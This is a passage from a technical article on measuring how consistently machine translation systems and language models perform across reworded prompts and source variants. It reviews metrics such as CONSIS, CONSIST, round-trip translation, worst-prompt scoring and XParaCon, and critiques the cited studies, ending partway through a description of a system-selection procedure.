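A *linguistic test suite* is a collection of sentences chosen because they contain particular constructions, such as passives, relative clauses or questions. For each sentence, the tester checks whether the system translated the construction correctly. WMT invites researchers to contribute such suites. The results can show which constructions a system tends to mistranslate.

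A suite measures accuracy on a construction, while a variant test measures whether a model does equally well on two versions of the same sentence. Suppose a model correctly translates 90 of 100 active sentences and 90 of their 100 passive rewrites. It could get these scores by failing on the same ten sentences in both forms, in which case changing the grammar made no difference. It could also get them by failing on ten actives and the passives of ten other sentences, so that 20 pairs have one good translation and one bad one.

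If a model translates 90 percent of active sentences correctly but only 75 percent of passive ones, and the two groups contain unrelated sentences, the gap may exist because the passives are longer or use rarer words. Rewriting each sentence in the other form removes most of that uncertainty. A tester who already has a test suite can use it to find constructions the model translates poorly, then make variants of those sentences to check whether the grammar is responsible.

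### Translating mathematics into formal languages

A computer can check part of a translation into a formal language. Lean and Isabelle are proof assistants, programs in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify. *Autoformalization* is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's formal language. A statement *compiles* if the proof assistant accepts it as well formed.

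*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (Moore and Shah, 2025) tested whether rewording a problem changed the result. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, first wrote English paraphrases of existing formal statements. Each model then translated the original English and both sets of paraphrases into formal language. The table shows the percentage of Lean translations that compiled on the first attempt.

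| Translating model | Original English | Paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | Paraphrased by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5 | 45.3 | 47.2 |

The same paraphrases helped Claude and slightly hurt GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's drop is only about ten of the 371 statements, so it could be chance, but Claude's improvement is much larger. In Isabelle, whether paraphrasing helped depended on the number of attempts. With its own paraphrases, Claude's success rate on the first attempt fell from 10.7 to 8.2 percent, while the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts compiled rose from 57.8 to 70.9 percent.

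The paraphrases may have helped Claude because the models wrote them from the formal statements that the translations were supposed to recover. Each paraphrase may therefore have followed the formal statement's structure more closely than the original English did. To test ordinary rewording, a researcher would have to paraphrase the English without looking at the formal version.

Moore and Shah checked that the two English versions had the same meaning by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were. The scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, which they considered high, but a paraphrase that left out a condition such as "positive" could score just as well.

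Compiling also doesn't show that a translation kept the meaning of the source. If a problem is about every positive integer and the translation says every integer, Lean will accept the statement even though it may now be false. BLEU and the share of statements that compile can also move in opposite directions. For GPT-4o-mini in Lean, paraphrasing raised BLEU from about 10 to 15, but fewer statements compiled.

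A stronger check would be to try to prove in the proof assistant that the translations of two wordings imply each other. The tester would have to limit the proof to simple steps, such as renaming a variable or rearranging an equation, because any two theorems imply each other in formal logic, even if one is about triangles and the other about prime numbers. A successful proof would be good evidence that the two translations agree, though someone would still have to check that they match the original problem.

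## Measures that compare translations with each other

A tester without reference translations can still measure consistency by comparing a model's translations of the same source sentence with each other. This works for any text, but it can't show whether any of the translations is correct.

### Average similarity between pairs

The simplest measure scores the similarity of each pair of translations from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. If three prompts produce translations A, B and C, it averages the scores for A and B, A and C, and B and C.

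| Pair | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A and C | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0.54 |

The average is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.54) / 3 = 0.68. It would be the same if all three pairs scored 0.68, but then the translations would all differ moderately, whereas here two are nearly the same and the third differs more from both. A tester can identify the third by averaging each translation's similarity to the other two, which gives 0.75 for A, 0.72 for B and 0.57 for C.

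C is therefore the translation to read first, though it may not be the wrong one. If the first two prompts both led the model to drop a "not", C could be the only correct translation.

Adding more prompts makes an odd translation harder to notice in the average. Each of n translations appears in 2/n of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so C affects two thirds of the pairs when there are three prompts but only a fifth when there are ten. If nine of ten prompts gave identical translations and the tenth gave a completely different one, the average similarity would still be 0.80. It helps to report the lowest similarity as well.

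### CONSIS and ROBUST

Niu and colleagues defined one measure of output consistency and one of quality stability, both for a source sentence with a small change such as a typo:

CONSIS = Sim(y′δ, y′)

ROBUST = TQ(y′δ, y) / TQ(y′, y)

Here y′ is the translation of the original source, y′δ is the translation of the changed source, and y is the reference. TQ is any quality score, and Sim is any similarity measure that gives the same result in either order. Swapping the output and the reference changes the BLEU score, so the researchers computed BLEU both ways and took the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower figure.

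In their example, one model scores 40 BLEU on clean text and 38 on changed text, so its ROBUST is 0.95. Another scores 37 on both, so its ROBUST is 1. The first model is more sensitive to the change but still the better choice for the changed text.

They tested the measures on Transformers that translated between English and four other languages. The models used one of three methods to split words into pieces. BPE always splits a word the same way, while the other two vary the split during training, which should help a model cope with unfamiliar spellings. The table shows results for English to German with about one word in ten misspelled. All figures are out of 100.

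| Splitting method | BLEU, clean | BLEU, misspelled | ROBUST | CONSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 39.7 | 29.4 | 74.0 | 60.6 |
| SentencePiece | 39.9 | 31.9 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| BPE-Dropout | 39.7 | 33.1 | 83.6 | 70.7 |

The models are almost equal on clean text, but both new measures distinguish them and rank them in the same order. When the researchers also varied the amount of noise, the correlation between CONSIS and ROBUST was 0.91 to 0.98 within each language pair. They concluded that, for models like these, CONSIS can replace ROBUST when there are no reference translations.

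That correlation arises partly because more noise lowers both measures and both use BLEU. It also doesn't hold between languages. With the same kind of misspellings, the BPE model for English to Japanese had a higher ROBUST than the German one (81.7 versus 74.0) but a lower CONSIS (54.8 versus 60.6). The Japanese translations changed more in wording but lost less quality, so a tester shouldn't use CONSIS to decide which language a model handles more reliably.

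Niu and colleagues call consistency "sufficient but not necessary" for robustness. It isn't necessary because a model can switch between two good translations. A model that makes the same mistake with and without a typo in the input has a perfect CONSIS and also a ROBUST of 1, because identical translations get identical scores (if the score is zero, the ratio is undefined). Consistency is therefore sufficient for robustness as they define it, but it doesn't show that the model translates correctly despite the typo.

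Even under their definition, the claim is certain to hold only when the translations are identical, because two very similar translations can still differ by a "not".

### Counting identical translations

Some changes to a source sentence have no natural equivalent in the target language. In Japanese, a speaker can say "she returned the book to me" with a more informal verb or a masculine word for "me", and the same English translation is reasonable each time. Bremerman, Ren and May (2022) studied such changes in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*. Whether a change qualifies depends on the language pair, since another target language might have its own masculine word for "me".

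Their measure, CONSIST, puts identical translations into groups and ranks the groups from largest to smallest:

CONSIST = (1/n) × (g₁/1 + g₂/2 + g₃/3 + …)

Here n is the number of source variants and g₁ is the size of the largest group. CONSIST gives less weight to each additional translation. The most common translation has full weight, the second has half and the third has a third. If 1,000 variants produce one translation 750 times, a second 200 times and a third 50 times, CONSIST is (750 + 100 + 16.7) / 1,000, or about 0.87. The final score is the average over all sets of variants.

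The lowest possible CONSIST score falls as the number of variants grows. If every translation is different, the score is 0.61 with three variants, 0.29 with ten and 0.02 with 300. A score of 0.61 could therefore mean complete disagreement among three variants or fairly good agreement among many.

The measure also penalizes a changed comma as much as a mistranslation. Translations A, B and C from the earlier example would score 0.61, even though A and B are nearly the same. Bremerman and colleagues defend this strictness for software in which a tiny difference can cause errors later, but warn that the measure may not suit long sentences. As an alternative, they averaged BLEU over all pairs of translations, which ranked four versions of a Portuguese-to-English model in the same order as CONSIST. This is much slower, since 300 translations form 44,850 pairs.

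Their data came from the language-learning company Duolingo, which had collected an average of about 300 accepted translations for each English sentence. The researchers reversed the translation direction, so that hundreds of sentences in another language shared one English reference. They then measured the multilingual model M2M-100 before and after extra training on such data.

| Extra training | Portuguese, BLEU | Portuguese, CONSIST | Japanese, BLEU | Japanese, CONSIST |
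|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 54.7 | 44.6 | 52.4 |
| Most common wording of each sentence | 51.2 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 60.0 |
| Ten random wordings | 67.3 | 72.3 | 65.2 | 73.8 |
| All wordings | 66.7 | 77.6 | 55.3 | 75.2 |

Training on ten random wordings greatly improved both quality and consistency, but in other comparisons one rose while the other fell. Training on the most common Portuguese wording raised BLEU slightly and lowered CONSIST by 7 points. For Japanese, training on all the wordings instead of ten raised CONSIST slightly but lowered BLEU by 10 points, so choosing by CONSIST alone would have selected the worse model.

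Before the extra training, M2M-100 correctly translated a Portuguese request not to wake someone when it began with *por favor* ("please"), but with the rarer synonym *por obséquio*, the translation began "For obsession". The training also helped with languages it didn't include. After the model trained on ten wordings in another language, its CONSIST score for Korean rose from 58.5 to 73.2. But the improved models did worse on some other kinds of text. Variants made by a program also helped much less than those written by people.

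### What each measure counts as a difference

Most similarity measures give partial credit, but which changes count as small depends on the measure. The table compares "The doctor did not examine the child" with three other translations. The first reverses the meaning, while the other two preserve it.

| Measure | The doctor did examine the child. | The physician hasn't examined the child. | The child was not examined by the doctor. |
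|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Different | Different | Different |
| Edit distance, in words | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| chrF | Most similar | Least similar | In between |
| Sentence embeddings | Often similar | Similar | Similar |
| Judge model asked about meaning | Different | Same | Same |

**Edit distance** (Levenshtein distance), which the Spanish–Czech study used, ranks the only wrong translation as the closest match. It also penalizes changes in word order heavily, because moving a phrase means deleting it in one place and inserting it in another.

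**chrF** penalizes reordering less, since "the child" and "the doctor" contain the same character sequences wherever they appear. It still gives the wrong translation the highest similarity score. Comparing parse trees would have a different weakness, because it ignores which words fill the grammatical roles.

A **sentence embedding** represents meaning as a list of numbers, as COMET does. A program treats each list as a direction in space and compares two embeddings by the angle between them. Synonyms and reordering usually change the angle only slightly, but so may a missing "not", because the two sentences are still about the same doctor, child and examination.

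A **judge model** is a language model that compares the translations as instructed. The tester can tell it to ignore differences in wording but treat a changed number as a serious difference, which none of the other measures allows. The table shows the answers a good judge should give, but a real judge can make mistakes. The judge also has to understand the language of the translations, and many models are weak in the languages where reference translations are scarce.

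### Translating there and back

*Round-trip translation* avoids that last problem. The model translates an English text into another language and back, and the tester compares the result with the original, so the judge only needs to know English. In *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, van Zaanen and Zwarts note that lay people often test translation systems this way, but that people who work with such systems distrust the method.

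Hong, Yu and You (2025), in *ConsistencyChecker*, translate text into another language and back several times because small changes of meaning can accumulate. A language model first writes ten English paragraphs of about 400 words in the style of a news site. The model under test then translates each paragraph into three languages, typically French, German and Spanish, and back into English. Each of the three new English versions goes through all three languages again. After three rounds, each original paragraph is the root of a tree that ends in 27 final English versions.

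The score for one path through the tree is the similarity between its first and last texts. The tree's score is the average over all paths of the same length, and the final score is the average across the ten trees. Hong and colleagues used three rounds and measured similarity with embeddings, and also tried BLEU. The table shows six of the eight models, all now old, with scores out of 100.

| Model | Embeddings | BLEU |
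|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 97.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.0 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 80.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.9 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 36.6 |

The ranking of the models depends on the similarity measure. The smallest Qwen model ranks above both Llama models by embedding similarity but far below them by BLEU. The BLEU order is more plausible here, because Llama-3.1-70B is almost 50 times larger than that Qwen model. Perhaps the Llama models usually kept close to the original wording but sometimes lost most of the text, which would lower the embedding score more than the BLEU score.

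The tree can show where a failure began. In one case, Qwen-2.5-7B shortened a paragraph from about 290 tokens to about 40 on its first trip through French. The similarity fell to 0.33, and the later versions on that branch were no better. The similarity stayed above 0.86 on the first trips through German and Spanish.

Hong and colleagues also compared their scores with automatic rankings from WMT 2024 and found correlations above 0.8 for Czech to Ukrainian and English to Chinese. One very weak model, Phi-3-Medium, accounts for much of the Czech-to-Ukrainian correlation. It scored 44.9, while the other five models all scored above 95. Their figures give a correlation of almost 1 with COMET-Kiwi when all six models are included, but only 0.68 without Phi-3-Medium. The English-to-Chinese result is more convincing, with a correlation of about 0.92 and no such outlier. But the WMT rankings came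 from metrics, so neither result shows that people would rank the models the same way.

Scores also depend on which model writes the paragraphs. When the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B wrote them, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 71.9 to 30.8, below the smaller Llama model's 61.7. Hong and colleagues' description of the rankings as stable is hard to accept for the two Llama models.

### Round trips with a judge model

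M-GATE, the benchmark by Burkert and colleagues, uses judge models to assess whether meaning survives a single round trip. Each tested model translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages, then translates them back in separate requests so that it can't see the original. Three judge models from different companies score each result from 1 to 5. For all but the simplest sentences, the judges also receive a description of the meaning that must survive. They may give full marks to "raining heavily" when the original was "raining cats and dogs".

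To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 round trips. The judges' average scores correlated with the linguists' average scores at 0.78, and the correlation was about as high for languages with little training data as for widely used ones. This is good evidence that the judges can compare two English sentences. But the linguists didn't see the translations in between, so the check provides little evidence about the quality of those translations.

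On the harder half of the sentences, scores rescaled from 0 to 1 averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. The models translated numbers and idioms fairly well but often failed to preserve who did what. "She dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed", a change that an embedding-based measure could easily fail to detect.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) extends the round trip by translating 200 English texts through chains of four languages, such as Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, before returning to English. A judge deducts points for errors, and a text passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100. Gemini 3 Flash passed 97 percent of the time on chains of widely used languages and 59 percent on the two hardest chains, where the next best model passed 32 percent of the time.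 Long chains expose weak models, but the final score can't show which language caused the errors.

A separate test used single round trips through seven languages and compared the scores with user ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94. With only six model configurations, this means the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent configurations. The result is encouraging, but it isn't direct evidence about translation, because LMArena users rate answers to all kinds of requests.

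### Why a good round trip can hide a bad translation

A round trip combines two translations, so its score doesn't show how well the model translates in each direction. If a model preserves the meaning of 90 percent of sentences in each direction, and the failures are independent, about 81 percent will keep their meaning after a round trip. A model that is perfect in one direction and preserves 81 percent in the other would get the same score. Three round trips involve six translations, so the first model would preserve about 53 percent.

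Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives examples of how translating a text into another language and back can make a good translation look bad or a bad one look good. An online system translated "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, but then translated the Italian back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". The same system translated "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese that left "tat" untranslated, but the translation back was "tit for tat", which would get a perfect score.

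Somers then tested whether such cases average out over longer texts. Five free online systems translated four texts of about 100 sentences each, then translated the results back. The correlation between the BLEU scores of the outward translations and those of the round trips was −0.04, so the round-trip scores did not help identify good translations. With another word-matching metric, the correlation was higher but still modest, at 0.61.

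Word-by-word translation explains much of this. When these systems couldn't analyze a sentence, they translated each word separately, and translating back the same way recovered many of the original words. These matches raised the BLEU score even when the words were in the wrong order. One sentence came back as nonsense beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us" and still scored 0.59 out of 1. Somers acknowledged that human ratings might have given a different result.

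A judge that reads for meaning would reject that nonsense, and current models rarely translate word by word, so Somers' figures probably overstate the problem today. To test the older objections, Skorobogat and colleagues sent each of 60 sentences containing idioms, ambiguous words and other difficulties through the same eight chains. The models ranked in much the same order as on the main benchmark. When an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, stronger models often kept it that way instead of repairing it. The researchers take this as a sign that round trips expose errors in current models.

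Their finding helps with only one of the two objections. If the model doesn't repair awkward phrasing on the way back, a clumsy outward translation is more likely to lower the score. But a literal translation of an English idiom becomes the original idiom again when the model translates it back literally. A model that wrote *Es regnet Katzen und Hunde* for "It's raining cats and dogs" would get a perfect score, although Germans don't use that expression. Translating literally in both directions could therefore make this error harder to detect.

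An even simpler failure is to leave the English sentence untranslated. If the model returns it unchanged in both directions, the final output matches the original exactly. A program that identifies the language of the first translation can catch this.

To compare two prompts, a tester can translate the same sentence with each, then translate both results back using the same model and return prompt. Differences between the returned sentences are then more likely to come from the outward translations, though the return model can still introduce errors. Using a different model for the return than for the outward translation makes it less likely that a mistake will be reversed on the way back and go unnoticed. Idioms translated word for word can still come back intact, so someone who reads the target language should check a sample of the outward translations.

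## Measures of how far quality moves

A tester can check whether a variant makes a model's translations worse by scoring every translation for quality and summarizing how much the scores change. ROBUST does this for a single change to the source. With more variants, there are several ways to summarize the scores, and the choice can affect which model appears more reliable.

### Range, standard deviation and worst case

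The invented models A and B both averaged 0.85 over four prompts, but B's score fell to 0.62 on the last prompt while A's barely changed. Three common measures clearly distinguish the two models.

| Measure | Meaning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Highest score minus lowest | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the average | 0.007 | 0.134 |
| Worst case | Lowest score | 0.84 | 0.62 |

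The standard deviation is the only one of the three that uses every score:

SD = √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² / n )

Here xᵢ is the score on variant i, x̄ is the average and n is the number of variants. Model B's scores differ from its average by 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and −0.23. The squares of these differences average about 0.018, and the square root of that is 0.134. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 0.155, so a tester with few variants should state which formula they used.

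*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains models to give steadier answers, reports the standard deviation because a single outlier can change the range a lot. In a reliability test, though, the outlier may be a prompt that some users type. The standard deviation also treats unusually high and unusually low scores the same way. A model that scores 0.90 three times and 0.60 once has the same standard deviation as one that scores 0.60 three times and 0.90 once. Their ranges and worst cases are also equal, and only the averages (0.825 and 0.675) show that the first model is better.

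Some researchers combine quality and stability in one number. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends choosing a measure by its purpose: the best score for a product with one fixed prompt, and the average for developers who want to report how a new model handles rewording. For a chatbot or a platform with many uses, it proposes a combined score:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

This formula gives a low score when a model's best result is far above its average. On a rhyming task, two models reached 0.74 with their best prompts but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15, so their combined scores would be about 0.3. The formula works less well for models A and B. Model A gets 0.86 × 0.99 = 0.851 and model B gets 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. B scores slightly higher despite its failure on prompt 4 because that failure affects the result only through the average, and B's high best score makes up for it.

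*Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses the same three scores. It also defines a "minimum performance", which is the lowest score among all models for a given prompt. This differs from the worst case in a reliability test, which is one model's lowest score across all prompts.

### When gains and losses cancel

The scores for models A and B are averages over many sentences. A tester can also compute the spread for each sentence and then average the spreads, which may give a very different result. Suppose a model translates four sentences under two prompts.

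| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.775 |

The averages for the two prompts are equal, so their range is zero. But the first sentence loses 0.30 when the prompt changes and the second gains 0.30, which makes the average range per sentence 0.15. The range of the averages cannot exceed the average range per sentence, because changes in opposite directions cancel when the scores are averaged. A large gap between two prompts' averages therefore means that scores for individual sentences changed, but those scores may also have changed when the gap is small.

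A *threshold measure* gives the share of sentences that score above a chosen threshold under every variant. With a threshold of 0.7, three of the four sentences pass under each prompt but only two pass under both, so the result is 50 percent. This is easy to explain to someone deciding whether to use the model, but the choice of threshold depends on the metric. On COMET, even the Galen translation that specialists scored 0 would have passed a threshold of 0.7.

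A threshold also hides any change in quality that doesn't cross it. Similarly, Faghih and colleagues found that on math problems, stronger models were fairly stable in whether they answered correctly, but their answers still varied noticeably.

For measures computed sentence by sentence, chrF or COMET is a better choice than BLEU, which is meant for whole test sets.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed a measure of this kind for language models in general. For each test item, it takes every pair of prompts, finds the difference between their scores, and averages the differences:

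S = average of |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| over all pairs of prompts

Y(p) is the quality score, from 0 to 1, of the answer to prompt p. PromptSensiScore is the average of S over all items. If models A and B had translated just one sentence, with the scores given earlier, their PromptSensiScores would be 0.01 and 0.17.

This measure can be used for translation unchanged, since it works with any quality score between 0 and 1. But Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if it scores below 0.1, and that cutoff doesn't carry over to translation. On a metric like COMET, which barely separated the worst Galen passages from the rest, an unreliable model could easily stay below 0.1.

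Measuring the spread per item can show an improvement that accuracy does not. When Zhuo and colleagues added example questions and answers to the prompt for a set of school science questions, the models' accuracy hardly rose, but their sensitivity to the wording clearly fell. Most of the reduction came from the first example.

### How much of the movement is noise

Random variation in sentence scores mostly cancels out when the scores are averaged. If each sentence's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 1,000 sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.003. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) had three small language models translate between English and eight other languages, sampling five translations of each source sentence. Within a language, most of the standard deviations they estimated were below 1 BLEU or chrF++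 point. A tester can therefore detect fairly small differences between two prompts by comparing their averages, but less reliably by comparing their scores on a single sentence.

The scoring can add noise too. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model decides whether one model's answer beats another's. Three runs of the same judging setup gave overall scores of 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, but an average of 21.2 percent of the verdicts on individual questions changed between two runs. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini as the judge moved the overall score by 0.18 points and changed 38.3 percent of the verdicts.

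A judge model that scores translations will probably show some of this variation. Having it score the same translation several times shows how much of the spread across prompts could come from the judge. The percentages above apply to verdicts of win, tie or loss, and a judge that marks translation errors against clear instructions may vary less.

### Worst-prompt scoring

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue that the worst case should be a main result, because users can't be expected to find the best wording. They took requests from a benchmark of everyday tasks and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, which people checked and corrected. Seven models, all now old, answered every version. A judge model estimated how likely each answer was to beat one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers averaged each request's lowest score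 across all requests.

Llama-2-70B averaged 29.2 percent over all versions but only 9.4 percent on the worst version of each request. The second figure is a lower limit on the model's performance in the test, since hardly any user would happen to choose the worst of 11 wordings every time.

The worst case also depends on how many versions the tester tries. Cao and colleagues calculated what Llama-2-70B would have scored with fewer.

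| Versions of each request | Average | Worst | Best | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 29.2 | 14.0 | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| 11 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 45.5 |

They considered ten paraphrases enough because the figures level off. But the last one still lowered the worst score by about half a point, more than 5 percent of its value. Two models' worst cases or ranges are comparable only if both models were tested on the same number of variants.

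Part of this decline would occur even if wording made no difference. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below the true value, and the gap grows with the number of scores. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest of four scores will be about 0.05 below the average and the lowest of ten about 0.08 below it. A tester can estimate this effect by repeating one prompt as many times as there are variants and taking the lowest score.

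A tester also can't find a bad prompt once and reuse it for every model. The same version of a request was the worst for all three Llama models on only 2 percent of requests. Models also couldn't reliably identify bad wordings. Cao and colleagues showed four models the best and worst versions of a request and asked which would lead to a better answer. The most accurate model chose correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

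To adapt this method to translation, a tester has to replace the chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo with a translation quality score. Cao and colleagues reworded whole requests, including any material the model had to work on, but a translation test should vary the instruction and the source sentence separately. Someone should also read the lowest-scoring translations, because selecting the lowest scores tends to select the metric's mistakes as well as the model's.

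### XParaCon

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) introduced XParaCon, a measure of how steadily a model answers multiple-choice questions in three wordings. The model answers each wording eight times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the share of correct answers is its accuracy on that wording. The score comes from the standard deviation of the three accuracies, averaged over all questions:

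XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

The minus sign makes higher scores better, and each additional point means the average standard deviation is half as large. A score of 2 corresponds to 0.25 and a score of 3 to 0.125. If a model's accuracy never changes, the logarithm is undefined.

The measure does not capture how good the answers are. On math questions, Mistral-7B was right 34 percent of the time and scored 2.73 on the measure, while Llama-3.1-8B was right 74 percent of the time and scored 1.92. By this measure the much weaker model is more consistent. The comparison is biased against Llama, however, because Choi used that model to select the questions, keeping only those it answered correctly in all eight orders for one or two of the three wordings. This selection was bound to make Llama look unstable.

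Additional training on paraphrased questions raised Llama's consistency score on math (XParaCon) to 2.32 but lowered its accuracy from 73.8 to 68.5 percent, a decline that the consistency score alone would not have shown.

In a translation test, a quality score would replace accuracy. There are no answer choices to shuffle, but the tester could average the scores of several sampled translations for each wording, which would also reduce variation unrelated to wording. XParaCon values depend on the scoring scale. On scores from 0 to 1, standard deviations of 0.007 and 0.134 give values of about 7.1 and 2.9. On scores from 0 to 100, the same two models would get 0.5 and −3.7. The plain standard deviation is easier to understand, and the logarithm adds little unless the models differ enormously in stability.

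### Sensitivity and consistency by category

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, designed two measures for classification, where a model puts each text into one of a fixed set of categories. *Sensitivity* measures how evenly a text's labels spread over the categories when the instruction changes:

sensitivity = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀ / ln C

C is the number of categories, and p꜀ is the share of rewordings for which the model chose category c. The score is 0 if the model always chooses the same category and 1 if it chooses all of them equally often. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a tester can use it on unlabeled text.

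Errica and colleagues showed how this helps with debugging. They had Llama 3 sort questions by the kind of answer they required, using 30 wordings of the instruction. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for a date, such as when the telephone was invented. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that dates belong in the "number" category, the share of correct labels for these ten questions rose from 51 to 86 percent.

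Their other measure, *consistency*, compares texts that belong in the same category. It is high if rewording the instruction leads to the same mix of labels for each text. The researchers suggest that shared mistakes on similar texts indicate a problem with the prompt, while different mistakes indicate a problem with the model.

Translations don't fall into fixed categories, and Errica and colleagues left extending their measure to other tasks for future work. One option is to have a person or judge model label each translation as good, slightly flawed or seriously wrong, and compute sensitivity from the labels. But sensitivity doesn't depend on the order of the labels, so switching between good and slightly flawed counts as much as switching between good and seriously wrong. It also doesn't depend on which label is more common. With two labels, a sentence that fails under one prompt in four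 scores 0.81, the same as a sentence that fails under three in four.

The consistency measure could compare source sentences of the same type. If a model mistranslates most passive sentences under the same two prompts, rewriting those prompts might help. If it mistranslates each passive sentence under a different prompt, a new prompt is less likely to solve the problem.

### Ten translations of every sentence

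None of these measures has a track record in translation. The largest direct study of how translation scores spread, by Wang and colleagues (January 2026), sampled ten translations of each sentence without changing the prompt or the source, so its results show how much quality varies by chance.

The data consisted of 11,947 source sentences in six translation directions, from English to Chinese, German and Russian, and from each of those languages to English. All 22 systems translated between English and Chinese, but only five translated the other pairs. The systems ranged from small translation networks to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and all are now well behind the best models.

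For each source sentence, the researchers computed the lowest, highest and average score of the ten translations, the standard deviation of those scores, and the score of one translation chosen at random. They then averaged each measure over the test set. The best of the ten usually scored higher than the system's single greedy translation, which they take as a sign that sampling can produce better translations. Some of that gain is a selection effect, since the highest of ten noisy scores will usually be above a single score.

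They then ranked the systems by their greedy translations and checked whether the scores for the ten samples gave a similar ranking. The table shows the rank correlations for English-to-Chinese translation.

| Score for the ten samples | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Best | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
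| One at random | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Standard deviation | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.87 | −0.89 |

Wang and colleagues expected better systems to vary less, which would give a strong negative correlation in the last row. They found almost no correlation with BLEU and chrF++, and concluded that a system's rank on single translations is a poor guide to its stability. Their COMET results contradict this, because on those metrics the better systems varied much less. They label the COMET figures as coming from five systems, but five systems can't produce a rank correlation of 0.87 without ties, so the figures probably come from all 22.

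The metrics may disagree because BLEU and chrF++ scores can vary as much for a good system that switches between two correct phrasings as for a poor one that switches between correct and incorrect translations. The spread of COMET scores is probably a better guide to quality stability, but good systems have less room to vary if their scores are near the top of the scale.

### Does the worst translation decide the ranking?

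The study's best-known claim, the "Buckets Effect", is that a system's worst translations decide its rank, just as a bucket's shortest plank limits how much water it can hold. To test this, Wang and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10 to 20 and 50 for five systems and checked whether the rankings changed. The table gives rank correlations for 20 and 50 samples, where 1 means the same order.

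| Ranking by | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET | COMET-Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Average | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Best | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.9 |

The ranking by worst translation never changed on these metrics, but the ranking by average was just as stable on three of the four. With five systems, a correlation of 0.9 means that two adjacent systems swapped places, so the ranking by worst translation was more stable by only one swap, on BLEU. With 20 samples, both rankings had a correlation of 0.9 on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference. The results do show that the best of several translations is a poor basis for ranking systems.

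Five systems are also too few to test the claim well. If they are the five the researchers used to study temperature, their greedy BLEU scores were 15.4, 28.3, 39.4, 42.0 and 44.0. Almost any measure would rank the first two below the others, so only the top three could easily change order.

A more basic problem is that a ranking can be stable without being meaningful, as an alphabetical list of the systems would be. To show that the worst translation decides how good a system is, the researchers would need to show that the worst score predicts an independent ranking, such as one based on human ratings, better than the average score does. They had no human ratings. The closest test available is the comparison with greedy translations, where the worst and average scores did almost equally well.

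Technical failures can also distort the worst score. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 often returned empty responses because of network timeouts or overloaded servers, which lowered its scores. One empty response in ten ruins a sentence's worst score but lowers its average by only about a tenth. Users would notice an empty response too, but a tester should count these failures separately and retry the requests before judging the translations.

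The study ends with a procedure for choosing systems, called ExpectoSample. It has two steps:

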